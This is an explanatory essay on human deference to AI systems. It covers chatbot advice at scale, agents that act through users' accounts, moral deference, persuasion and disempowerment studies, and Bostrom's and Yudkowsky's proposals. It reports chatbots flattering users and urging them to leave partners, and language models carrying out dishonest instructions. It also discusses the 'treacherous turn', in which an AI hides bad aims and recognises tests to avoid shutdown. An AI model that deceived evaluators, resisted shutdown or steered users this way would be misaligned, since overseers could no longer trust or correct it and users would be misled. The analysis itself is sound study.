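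The law professors Hartzog and Silbey are far more pessimistic than either man. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, they call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions" such as courts, universities and the press. They argue that AI damages these institutions even when people use it as its designers intended. People who hand over skilled work to AI lose the skill, and automating decisions removes the moments when people would have stopped to reflect or argue. AI also isolates people, and institutions depend on personal bonds for their shared purpose and for disagreement in good faith.

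The colonoscopy study gives the first point some support, and Robodebt supports the second, since automation removed the officers most likely to notice a false debt. Neither shows that damage is inevitable, and the Swedish mammography trial found more cancers while keeping radiologists in charge. The third point conflicts with Rama's argument. Hartzog and Silbey value the relationships inside an institution as a source of its legitimacy, whereas in a country of cousins those relationships may be how a contract gets to the wrong company. Both can be true of the same office. A government that automates the work removes the well-connected colleague who might arrange a favour, but also the one who might notice it and call a prosecutor.

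### Whether citizens would prefer AI to politicians

Survey results on this question vary widely with the wording. In 2019, IE University in Spain asked Europeans how they felt about letting an AI make important decisions about running their country, and 25 percent were in favour. In 2021, it asked people in 11 countries about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an AI with access to respondents' data, and 51 percent of Europeans were in favour. Support was 66 percent in Spain and 75 percent in China, while 69 percent of British respondents and 60 percent of Americans were opposed.

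Enthusiasm for AI probably didn't double in two years. The later question combines two proposals, and someone who only wants fewer politicians might say yes to both. It also leaves out who would build or control the AI. With 2,769 respondents across 11 countries, or about 250 in each, the national figures could easily be off by six percentage points. Both surveys came before ChatGPT, so opinion may have changed since.

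A 2020 experiment by Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich comes closer to the choice governments face. They asked 572 people to judge EU decisions made by politicians alone, by AI alone, or by both together. Respondents thought politicians alone gave citizens the most say. They rated the joint arrangement about as highly as politicians alone on the quality of the process and its results, and tended to see AI alone as illegitimate. Rama's promise that people will keep the final decision fits these preferences better than his original promise of an incorruptible minister. But respondents were judging written descriptions, so they had no way to tell whether the politicians would ever disagree with the AI.

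## Chatbots as advisers on personal and moral choices

Parliament can stop a government from letting software award contracts, but individuals decide for themselves whether to ask a chatbot for advice on a choice such as leaving a husband, and they can ignore the answer. As in the bank example, a chatbot used this way only gives information or advice. This would be the mildest form of deference discussed so far, except that so many people consult the same chatbot and some assistants have begun to act as well as advise.

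### One adviser for a billion people

According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week. Suppose a million of them ask whether to take a job in another city, the reasons for and against are about equal, and 5 percent do whatever the chatbot recommends. If OpenAI retrains the model and the share of answers in favour of moving rises from 50 to 60 percent, 5,000 more people will move. They will all be free to ignore the advice, but they won't be able to notice the change because each will see only one answer.

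Friends and relatives also give biased advice, but some are too cautious and others too bold, so many of their errors cancel out. A company that trains one assistant for everyone has a kind of central control over advice, even though it can't make users follow it. By Lazar's measures, its power over each person may be slight, but it extends to a huge number of people and an unusually wide range of their lives, from work to health to marriage.

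One objection is that a chatbot is in effect many advisers, since its answers depend on what users say about themselves and people can also ask a rival company's model. This variety helps with errors that come from ignoring someone's circumstances, but it doesn't remove a leaning that training has given to all the answers, and models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, a theoretical paper by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, finds that replacing specialised local AI systems with a single global one worsens what people learn in at least one respect.

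### Assistants that act through a user's accounts

OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots in September 2026. They can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). In December the company extended them from its $100-a-month plan to its $20-a-month plan. They can also sign in to websites through a password manager (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*).

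Dots can start work without a request. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a dot that detects that a television its user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. For purchases, the user sees the items and the total, picks a card and confirms with a fingerprint or face scan. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, notes that the company eventually wants agents to have more control.

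So a purchase is at the second level of the ladder for now, since it doesn't go through until the user agrees. But if a dot searches 300 flats and presents three, it has rejected 297 that the user will never see. It can gain real authority this way while the user keeps the formal right to decide. The user may also start to approve its suggestions out of habit, as the loan officer with ninety files might.

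A user's experience with a dot may be a poor guide to how well it will do next time. To save computing power, OpenAI now sends some tasks to models weaker than its best one, Forlini reports. If a user's dot has booked trains reliably for three months, she may trust it to answer her landlord, but a different model may handle that task.

Delegating to agents also affects how honestly people behave. In a study published in *Nature* in 2025, Nils Köbis and colleagues paid participants according to the number they reported after a die roll. About 95 percent were honest when they reported the number themselves, and about 75 percent were honest when they had to write explicit rules for a program to report it. Only 12 to 16 percent were honest when they set the program's goal on a dial between accuracy and profit, apparently because a vague goal let them profit from a lie without having to tell it.

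In other experiments in the same paper, language models carried out plainly dishonest instructions much more often than human agents did. Those models are now old, and the sums were small, so the figures may not hold for today's agents. But telling an agent to "get back as much of my deposit as you can" is a lot like turning the dial towards profit. The most effective safeguard tested was an explicit ban on cheating in the task instructions. A company could add this ban itself or ask its users to write it.

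### Four arguments for deferring

In late 2024 a joke spread online about schoolboys who "live by the Claude and die by the Claude", carrying Anthropic's chatbot everywhere and asking it what to do. Hundreds of people then adopted the identity. The Cosmos Institute's *Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude* treats the joke as a warning, but first sets out the case for handing decisions to AI. The case starts from the "outside view", the practice of judging a situation by the record of similar ones and not by one's own impression. Forecasters and insurers do better this way, as did Meehl's clerks with their formulas. A defender of deference extends the idea to morality with four arguments:

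- People neglect scale. One identifiable victim moves them more than thousands of statistical ones, and they give too little weight to the future.
- People are morally confused. Their intuitions evolved in small tribes, and a system with more knowledge might reach better conclusions about a complex society.
- People fail to coordinate. Climate change and pandemics call for joint action, which a system that advises everyone could arrange.
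- People fail to satisfy their own preferences. They drink too much and fall in love with the wrong person, and might be happier if they followed good advice.

The argument from scale depends on the assumption that partiality is a mistake. A mother who spends €200 on her daughter's school trip could have bought mosquito nets for strangers instead, but it isn't obvious that she made a mistake. The argument from moral confusion partly undermines itself, as the Cosmos Institute points out. If people have almost no idea what the best future looks like, they can't be confident that the AI should maximise expected value either.

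Coordination is a better reason to defer because, as Raz thought, an authority can help people coordinate without knowing more than they do. However, this works only if nearly everyone complies, so it is a stronger reason to defer to a law or a treaty than to a chatbot, which people may ignore.

The argument from preferences fits personal advice best. It is a modest version of Harari's prediction that algorithms will know us better than we know ourselves. It seems easy to test by asking users whether they are satisfied, but the institute replies that a system which shapes people's desires may itself produce the satisfaction that is taken as evidence for its advice.

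### Whether choosing for oneself is part of a good life

The institute replies mainly that a good life is a practice of "self-authorship", not a set of results. It argues that people develop judgement by making difficult choices and learning from their mistakes, and that their loyalties to particular people and projects make them who they are. It also argues that a program could not compare some goods, such as family love and courage in war, because they have no common scale. The institute adds that if too many people follow one decision rule, society loses the experiments that everyone learns from.

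Some people would clearly do worse alone. One example is a man who earns €2,200 a month and has lost about €400 of it on betting every payday for two years, or about €9,600 in total. He wants to stop but keeps failing. He could have an agent move his rent and savings out of reach on payday and block the betting sites.

If self-authorship requires him to face the temptation himself every month, the institute's reply is wrong about this case, because another loss is unlikely to teach him anything the first 24 did not. But he also directs his own life by setting up the agent, as someone does when she gives a friend her car keys before drinking. The institute could accept this, because it favours AI that improves people's ability to choose well without taking the choice away.

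Now suppose he spends €150 a month on trains to visit his brother in hospital, and the agent calculates that he would be happier if he went half as often. The calculation could be correct. But he goes because the patient is his brother, and the visits no longer express that in the same way if he lets the agent set the schedule. The institute's reply is convincing in this case. Together, the two cases suggest that the reply gives people a reason to be careful about which choices they hand over, but much less reason to make every choice themselves.

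The reply is weakest when a mistake harms someone other than the person who learns from it. The institute admits that learning by failure sometimes ends badly. If a father wrongly decides on his own that his child's fever can wait until Monday, he may become a wiser parent, but he has put the child at risk.

### Deferring on moral questions

Moral deference means believing that something is right or wrong because somebody else says so. Many people find this stranger than taking a doctor's word about a rash. The philosopher Alison Hills explained why in a 2009 paper, using the example of Eleanor, who likes meat but has realised that eating it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking them through, Eleanor asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it.

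Hills accepts that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong. But Eleanor lacks moral understanding, which involves grasping why it is wrong and being able to explain the reasons and apply them to new cases. She could not say whether the same reasons count against eggs or leather. When she refuses a steak, she does the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right. Hills concludes that people should seek understanding and think through moral advice instead of simply accepting it.

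David Enoch defended moral deference in 2014 by focusing on the people a bad decision would wrong. Suppose a manager has to settle 20 disputes over sick leave. She would treat six employees unfairly on her own, but only three if she followed a colleague with better judgement. If she insists on her own judgement because she values moral understanding, she treats three more employees unfairly. Enoch argues that she should defer when this lowers the risk of wronging others. He agrees that a person who needs to defer lacks something, since she isn't responding directly to what matters in the case, but he denies that this justifies putting others at greater risk.

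Enoch seems right about a decision that has to be made today. Hills better explains what the manager needs over a career, because without understanding she can't handle an unfamiliar dispute or notice that her colleague's judgement has got worse. The manager can partly satisfy both accounts by deferring now and asking for the reasons afterwards, but if another decision is always due, she may never ask. Enoch's argument does little to support deference on choices that mostly affect the person making them, and many of the questions people bring to chatbots are about such choices.

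### When the adviser is an AI trained by a company

Enoch's argument depends on evidence that the adviser has better judgement. The manager has such evidence if she has often disagreed with her colleague and later concluded that the colleague was right. With a very persuasive AI, she might have reached that conclusion only because the AI argued well. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* argues more generally that if AI systems can argue brilliantly but are not reliably truthful, finding an argument convincing is no longer good evidence that its conclusion is true.

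Ordinary experience doesn't help people much either in judging how far to trust a chatbot. Lack and colleagues compare a chatbot with a washing machine that predicts when its cycle will end. The owner soon learns how far to trust the prediction by seeing when the cycle actually ends. Someone told by a chatbot that she was right to cut off her sister gets no similar feedback. People may rely on the chatbot's fluent prose instead, and they rarely check what it says even when they can. Lack and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 1 percent of people who see Google's AI summaries click through to the source.

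The interests of the company behind a chatbot also matter. A colleague gains little from pleasing the manager, while a company wants its users to come back and usually trains its models partly on which answers people prefer. It can also replace the model overnight, so that last year's record was earned by a different one. A priest or a parent may have an agenda too, but a person can usually find out what a parent wants, and a parent's agenda affects one family rather than all of a chatbot's users.

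A chatbot has one advantage by Hills's standard, since it can explain a moral reason as often as the user asks and then argue the other side. This could help Eleanor understand why eating meat might be wrong. But the evidence so far suggests that explanations also make people more likely to accept the verdict.

### Experiments on conformity and persuasion

In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), Venerina, Koch and colleagues gave 165 people in Russia 18 moral dilemmas, mostly about whether to sacrifice one person to save several. A control group answered without any influence. The others first heard answers either from people on a video call who were secretly working for the researchers or from a supposed AI, which was really a set of recordings in a robotic voice. The AI gave some participants only its choice and gave others a sentence or two of moral reasoning as well. On 12 of the dilemmas,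 the answers participants heard went against what people normally think is right.

The researchers scored conformity on an index where lower scores mean more conformity. The average score was 1.12 with the human group, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 with the AI that did not. The difference between the first two could easily be due to chance, so a brief explanation made the AI about as influential as a unanimous group of people.

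Participants also wrote their answers privately. In the human group, 56 percent of spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6 percent for the AI that gave reasons. People often agreed with the group only to be polite, but they seem to have meant it when they agreed with this AI. Venerina and colleagues suggest that these changes of mind may last, but they did not test this. They also did not have a person give the same reasons as the AI, so the effect may come from hearing reasons and have little to do with AI. Each group had only about 41 people, and the index does not show how many changed their minds.

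Larger experiments have measured how persuasive real models are. In June 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford reported that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money (Hackenburg and colleagues, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*).

Hidden persuasion seems much weaker than open persuasion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, ran an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation.

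This is reassuring about secret campaigns, though even one point could decide a close election. It is less reassuring about advice, because someone who asks a chatbot whether to report a friend for tax fraud has invited it to argue, so the conversation is closer to the open kind.

### What happens when users push back

A careful user might test the chatbot's advice by disagreeing with it. To study how models respond, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, wrote 2,310 short conversations in which a simulated user rejects the model's answer without giving new evidence, for example by saying "That's baseless". They collected 32,340 replies from 14 models.

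The models apologised or agreed that the user had a point in 85 percent of replies, but kept their original claim in 65 percent. Even when they apologised, they kept it 59 percent of the time, so an apology is a poor indication of whether the model has changed its answer. Refusing to change was often correct, since about 96 percent of the first answers to factual questions were right, but advice cannot be checked in this way.

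GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8 percent of replies, while a small DeepSeek model did so in 40 percent. More capable models were not consistently firmer. Whether a user's objection succeeds may therefore depend more on how a company trained its model than on the objection's merit.

When users challenged advice, the models referred them to an outside expert or source in 57 percent of replies about health and 49 percent about law. The rate was lowest, at about 14 or 15 percent, for politics and religion, which include some of the most contested moral questions. This is presumably partly because no profession has the same standing on those questions as doctors have on health.

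### Disempowerment in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that chatbots were weakening people's control over their own lives. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the study used the company's data on 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers define a conversation as disempowering if it leads a person to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. Deference alone doesn't count, nor does losing a skill such as navigating by the stars.

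Because the researchers could not see users' values, they mostly measured the potential for such harm. A Claude model rated each conversation, and the researchers did not see the raw text. The most common severe problem was potential distortion of reality, as when the chatbot confirmed a user's belief in a plot against them. It appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean 76,000 such conversations daily.

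Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software. In some of the worst cases, the chatbot called a user's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user to leave. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages for the user and said when to send them.

Signs of actual harm were rarer. The researchers found that users had adopted distorted beliefs in about 720 conversations (0.048 percent) and taken actions they regretted in about 270 (0.018 percent). Some users had sent a message the chatbot wrote and then said "it wasn't me". The researchers detected no case in which someone had taken on a value judgement that was not their own. But they could only find such a case if the user recognised the problem and said so in the same conversation, and a person who has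 absorbed the chatbot's values may see no problem.

These figures could be too high or too low. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time, but on a four-level scale an error of one level can turn a mild case into a moderate one. The 8 percent figure could therefore be well off. It also describes risk, so some of those users may have received good advice they would still endorse.

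More worryingly, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. A company that trains its model to earn approval could therefore make the problem worse without intending to. Such conversations also became more common in the feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025, though this may only reflect a change in who sends feedback.

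### When good advice weakens shared knowledge

The harms discussed so far come from bad or manipulative advice. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a model in which accurate advice could also do damage in the long run. The model concerns the loss of knowledge that other people depend on, whereas the Polish colonoscopy study raised the possibility that doctors lose their own skill.

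Suppose a mother wants to know why her two-year-old son wakes at three every morning. She needs general knowledge about how small children sleep and particular knowledge about her son. By working on the problem, she learns about her son and also adds a little to general knowledge, perhaps by telling other parents on a forum what worked, though she gets no reward for helping them. If an AI tells her what to do, she has less reason to make the effort, and other parents lose her contribution.

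In the simplest version of the model, a decision succeeds only if both kinds of knowledge are good enough:

chance of success = G(X) × G(Y)

Here X is the precision of the shared knowledge and Y the precision of the particular knowledge. G converts a precision into the chance that a guess is close enough to the truth. Y is the sum of what the person knew already, what her effort adds and what the AI adds. The more the AI adds, the less her own effort improves the result. The next generation's shared knowledge is

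X(next) = 1 / (S + 1/(X + E))

where E is the community's combined effort and S is how quickly old knowledge goes out of date. If E falls, so does X.

The table shows an invented case in which effort e reduces a person's payoff by e²/2 and people start with a particular precision of 1. S is 0.25 and E is ten times e. The AI adds a precision of 1 in the second row and 3 in the third.

| | Success at first | Shared part right, long run | Particular part right, long run | Success, long run |
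|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60% | 83% | 72% | 60% |
| Fairly accurate AI | 71% | 76% | 85% | 65% |
| Very accurate AI | 79% | 61% | 95% | 58% |

The very accurate AI helps most at first, but people then make so little effort that shared knowledge decays and they end up slightly worse off than without AI. This happens even though each person is right to follow the advice. The less accurate AI is better in the long run.

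In this case shared knowledge shrinks but does not disappear. The "collapse" in the paper's title is its complete disappearance once the AI passes a certain accuracy. This can happen only if a 1 percent fall in the reward for effort reduces effort by more than 4 percent, which seems a large response for most things people learn.

The result also depends on several other assumptions. One is that particular knowledge is worthless without general knowledge, although in real life a good tip can work even when nobody knows why. Another, in the main version of the model, is that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. This is already false in some fields, and Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of AI used to design proteins. They show that if AI produces some general knowledge on its own, the stock of general knowledge falls to a positive level rather than to zero.

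The model also treats each generation as a set of identical people who make one choice and are then replaced. Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that real generations overlap and that including this would change the main results. Overlap might slow the decline without stopping it, because older people can keep knowledge alive for longer but can only pass on what they or someone else made the effort to learn.

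Some evidence supports the first step in the argument. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research showing that programmers ask and answer fewer questions on the website Stack Overflow now that they can ask a chatbot. This shows that people contribute less in public, but not that their decisions have become worse. An AI company may also learn from its users' conversations what parents once learned from a forum, which could preserve the knowledge but put it under the company's control.

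The MIT Stone Center's summary of the research describes a policy that would start with a temporary moratorium on AI agents, to rebuild public knowledge, and then permanently cap their accuracy. The cap would be hard to defend to a sick person who received worse advice so that others would keep learning. In the model, improving the way people pool what they learn always raises welfare, which suggests a better option. For example, a company could publish what its assistant learns about children's sleep, with users' consent and without their names, so that parents and rival advisers could use and check it.

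## Handing collective decisions to highly capable AI

A government that followed an AI system's advice on climate policy or a war would be choosing for everyone, while someone who follows a chatbot's advice about a job is choosing mainly for herself. The most general argument for letting AI guide collective decisions comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every field. Bostrom argues that such a system's beliefs would be more likely to be true than people's on most topics, so people should defer to it whenever feasible. He calls this the principle of epistemic deference, which EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference* describes as a rule of thumb.

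This is the argument about the hiker and the guide, extended to nearly every subject at once. But the principle only concerns belief, and knowing better does not by itself give a system the right to rule, any more than it gives that right to the experts who might judge Albania's tenders.

Bostrom applied the principle to the choice of goals for a superintelligence. If its builders program in their own moral views and are mistaken, a very powerful system will carry out the mistake thoroughly. A system told to maximise pleasure, for example, might rewire people's brains whether or not they wanted it. Muehlhauser and Helm discuss the proposal to give an AI goals that match what people want before it becomes too powerful for them to control, and think this may be the only lasting solution.

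Bostrom proposed leaving much of the moral thinking to the system. He had already argued in *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence* (2006) that, to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking, a superintelligence could easily do it better than people. But he added that its designers would decide what it originally wanted. A system might know exactly what is right and have no motive to do it.

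### What such a system should aim at

The best-known proposal for a goal of this kind is AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). In one of his examples, Fred wants a diamond and has to pick one of two boxes. He chooses box A, but the diamond is in box B. His "volition", or what he would choose if he knew the facts, is box B, so an AI that served his volition would give him that box.

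LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* describes an AI that would predict what everyone would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and were closer to the people we wish we were. It would then look for desires that these improved versions of humanity share. If nearly everyone's improved self would want to end malaria, the AI would have grounds to act. If half would want to live for a thousand years and the other half would hate the idea, it would have no agreed wish to carry out. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to need less agreement to refrain from an action than to take one.

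The proposal has two main attractions. First, it leaves room for moral progress. If the citizens of ancient Athens had built a powerful machine to enforce their values, it might still be enforcing slavery. Second, it gives people less reason to fight over who programs the machine, since the same procedure would consult everyone.

People's wishes may not converge even after long reflection. Deciding how to improve people is also partly a moral choice. To make a friend wiser, one person would send her to a philosophy class and another would send her to church, and she might come back with different values. The AI's builders have to pick a method or decide how the AI will pick one. They also have to decide whose wishes count, and infants, animals and people not yet born are hard cases.

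Bostrom considered telling the system to do what is morally right. This would avoid averaging over people with bad values, but morality might require more than people want to give. If morality required only maximising pleasure, the system might convert all available matter, including people, into whatever produces the most pleasure. Bostrom suggested that it could convert almost the whole accessible universe but leave the Milky Way for humanity, which would give up very little of the total. Even someone who favours deference may therefore want to limit it.

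Yudkowsky later wrote that coherent extrapolated volition was too ambitious a goal for the first powerful AI. In a 2025 book, he and Nate Soares argued that nobody should build a superintelligence with present methods because nobody knows how to give it a goal reliably.

### Whether anyone could tell that its aims are good

Bostrom's principle requires a system that is more reliable than people on the question at hand and that honestly reports its beliefs. Yudkowsky's proposal also requires that people's improved wishes agree to a useful extent, that the system can identify those wishes, and that its builders can make it care about them. Even if all these conditions were met, nobody could responsibly rely on such a system without evidence that its aims were good.

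Bostrom thinks an AI system's good behaviour could be misleading evidence that it can be trusted with decisions. A system with bad aims might behave well while it is weak to avoid being switched off, then change its behaviour once people can no longer switch it off. He calls this the "treacherous turn".

How much good behaviour proves depends on whether the system knows when someone is testing it. Suppose the chance that a new system has good aims is 50 percent, and that a system with good aims passes every test. One with bad aims gives itself away in 10 percent of tests, independently. After 20 passes, the chance that its aims are good is

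1/(1 + 0.9²⁰), or about 89 percent.

But if a system with bad aims can recognise every test, it always passes, and the chance stays at 50 percent no matter how many tests are run.

In 2015, Danaher compared Bostrom's reasoning to sceptical theism, the view that people cannot infer from terrible suffering that God has no good reason to allow it, because human understanding is too limited. Critics reply that someone who believes this can hardly trust any moral judgement. Danaher thought Bostrom's reasoning might have similarly drastic effects, which could either count against the reasoning or be a further reason to fear AI.

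An AI system's good behaviour is some evidence of good aims whenever the system can't be sure that it is safe to misbehave. Researchers can strengthen that evidence by disguising their tests or studying the system's internal workings. But in December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that the most capable models are getting harder to oversee.

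### Answers that people can check

In mathematics, people can accept an AI's answer without knowing its aims or whether it is honest, as long as they can check the answer themselves. Finding two numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes a while by hand, but anyone given 83 and 97 can confirm the answer in a minute by multiplying them.

A proof checker such as Lean verifies whole proofs. Somebody writes the theorem and the proof in a formal language, and a small program checks whether each step follows from the axioms or earlier steps by fixed rules. If one step fails, the program rejects the proof, however famous or persuasive its author is.

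In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, and wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. AI systems have since moved on to research mathematics, where the same kind of check is possible. Checking in Lean also exposes human mistakes. In 2023 the mathematician Terence Tao found a small error in one of his own papers while rewriting its proof in Lean. Once someone points out such an error, other mathematicians can confirm it without deciding whom to trust.

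Some trust is still necessary. A person has to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, because Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. People translated the Olympiad problems into Lean by hand for AlphaProof. Lean also doesn't check other things readers care about, such as whether a result is new or credits earlier work.

Some policy questions allow a similar check, at least in part.

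| Question | How people could check the answer | What they would still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Can this bus timetable run with 40 buses? | Work through it | Which districts should get more buses |
| How many hospital beds will the city need next month? | Wait and count | How many spare beds to pay for |
| Does extra tutoring raise test scores? | Run a randomised trial | Whether scores are worth the money |
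| Will this treaty prevent a war over 50 years? | Nothing that works in time | How much to give up for safety |
| How much should people sacrifice for later generations? | No agreed test | Nearly everything |

Checking a bus timetable is most like checking mathematics, because officials don't need to know how the system found it. Forecasts build up a track record when their outcomes are known soon, as in medicine and bail decisions. A government can test a policy in a trial if it can introduce the policy in some places and not others.

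Forecasts of rare events are much harder to judge. Suppose one system puts the risk of a major war at 1 percent a year and another puts it at 2 percent. Each year without a major war favours the first system slightly, by a ratio of 0.99 to 0.98. It would take about 295 such years in a row for the evidence to favour the first system by 20 to 1. A government choosing between the two systems' defence plans can't wait that long, and both systems would be obsolete by then.

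A system could break its advice into parts that people can check separately. If it recommends a carbon tax, economists can examine its estimate of how drivers respond to fuel prices, and lawyers can examine its reading of the constitution. This would catch many errors, but a policy argument can be correct in every sentence and still leave out the most important consideration. A report on a new dam might never mention the villages downstream, for example, and no tool detects that kind of omission the way a proof checker detects a missing step.

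An AI system's good record on questions people can check is some evidence that it will do well on questions they can't, since the same skills often help with both. The record is weaker evidence about the system's aims, because a system that wanted to mislead people would do so where they could not find out.

### How reliable present systems are

Current AI models do not seem reliable enough for Bostrom's principle to apply to them in general. They often sound more confident than their accuracy justifies, and they can lean towards what the user seems to believe.

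Language models can also be poor judges of their own work. In 2024 Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found that language models scored their own summaries higher than other summaries that people considered equally good. Newer models may be less biased, but a minister comparing a model's plan with her officials' plan should not rely on that model's assessment.

Models also differ widely in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this by taking the questions a model fails to answer correctly and calculating how often it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know.

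Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 out of 100 questions. The first guesses wrongly on 60 percent of the other 30 and declines to answer the rest, so 18 of its 88 answers are wrong. The second guesses wrongly on 10 percent and declines the rest, so three of its 73 answers are wrong. Although both models know the same amount, someone who defers to every answer will be wrong about 20 percent of the time with the first and 4 percent with the second.

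Faults like these count against general deference to today's models. But developers may reduce these faults, so they are weak evidence about whether people should ever defer to a much better model.

### Losing influence without a takeover

People could lose control of collective decisions even if no AI system ever tried to take it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give a six-step argument that this could happen through many ordinary decisions to use AI.

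1. Economies, states and cultures give people a fair amount of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People influence them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and also indirectly, because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
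5. A problem in one system spreads to others. Companies can use economic power to change the law, for example, and the new law can make them richer.
6. If the systems drift far enough from what people want, people may become unable to command resources or affect what happens, perhaps permanently.

Most of the argument rests on the indirect influence, which is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. Suppose a town gets 80 percent of its revenue from taxes on residents' wages. The council needs good schools and clean streets because it loses revenue when unhappy residents leave. Twenty years later, 80 percent of the revenue comes from an automated data centre that needs electricity and water but no schools. Residents can still vote, but when the budget is tight, the council has more to lose by annoying the data centre's owners than by closing a school. This change happens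 without bribery, and each year's budget looks sensible.

Kulveit and colleagues compare states that rely on AI instead of people to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens' taxes. Such governments have less reason to listen to citizens. AI might reduce governments' dependence on citizens more than oil does, because it could also replace soldiers, police and clerks. Automated forces might not refuse orders, as people sometimes do. In August 1991, for example, an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed.

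People could become richer and still lose influence over the economy. Workers now receive about 60 percent of American output, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of it. Suppose an economy produces 100 units and pays 60 in wages. If output grows tenfold and the workers' share falls to 10 percent, wages rise to 100, but workers direct only a tenth of the economy's income. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. If the share falls to 5 percent instead, wages drop to 50 even though the economy is ten times larger. People might then struggle to afford land and energy that AI-run businesses also want, which would be absolute disempowerment.

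A company that noticed the danger could not easily stop it alone, because it would lose customers if it kept people in charge of every purchase while its rivals let AI buy faster and more cheaply. Countries face similar pressure from military rivals. Workers also have less reason to train for jobs they expect to disappear, which makes replacing them more attractive. This argument differs from the earlier one about firms moving decisions to headquarters, in which people would still make the decisions.

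### Objections to the argument

The comparison with oil is disputed. In 2011 the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found that reliance on oil and minerals did not make them less democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that oil did become an obstacle to democracy after the 1970s, when many governments took control of their oil industries. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions can therefore survive when a government comes to depend less on its citizens, though Norway still needs its citizens' labour and taxes.

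The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt raised a different objection when *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared. He doubted the process would go so far if developers could cheaply make each AI system do what its user intends. People would then have far better help defending themselves than they do now. A shareholder could ask her AI to find out whether a company was acting against her interests and to vote accordingly, and a citizen could have an assistant read every bill in parliament.

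Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning individual systems is not enough. A loyal assistant can tell a resident that the council is about to close the school, but it can't restore the tax revenue that used to make the council listen to her. If every company has a loyal AI, each AI may also correctly advise its owner to replace staff before a rival does. Greenblatt's objection is strong for people who own a lot of shares or land, but weaker for people who own little and have lost their wages. The result might also be a world where only a few people keep control.

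*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises two similar scenarios, one by Kulveit and colleagues and one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for assuming that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose power. The assumption is doubtful because AI development depends on society, which includes factories to make the chips and investors who expect customers to have money to spend. If millions of people lost their incomes, the resulting unrest or slump might stop AI progress. But a slump in one country might only let another take the lead, and people could lose a lot of influence before any interruption.

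The argument therefore seems plausible as a warning about incentives, but its last step, that humans would permanently lose all influence, is much more speculative. Kulveit and colleagues call this loss a substantial risk, not a certainty, and admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it.

### Governments and companies on human control

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that nations should agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes his fear that AI will soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. He wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" in 2027, when Britain holds its presidency. It would have four parts:

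- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

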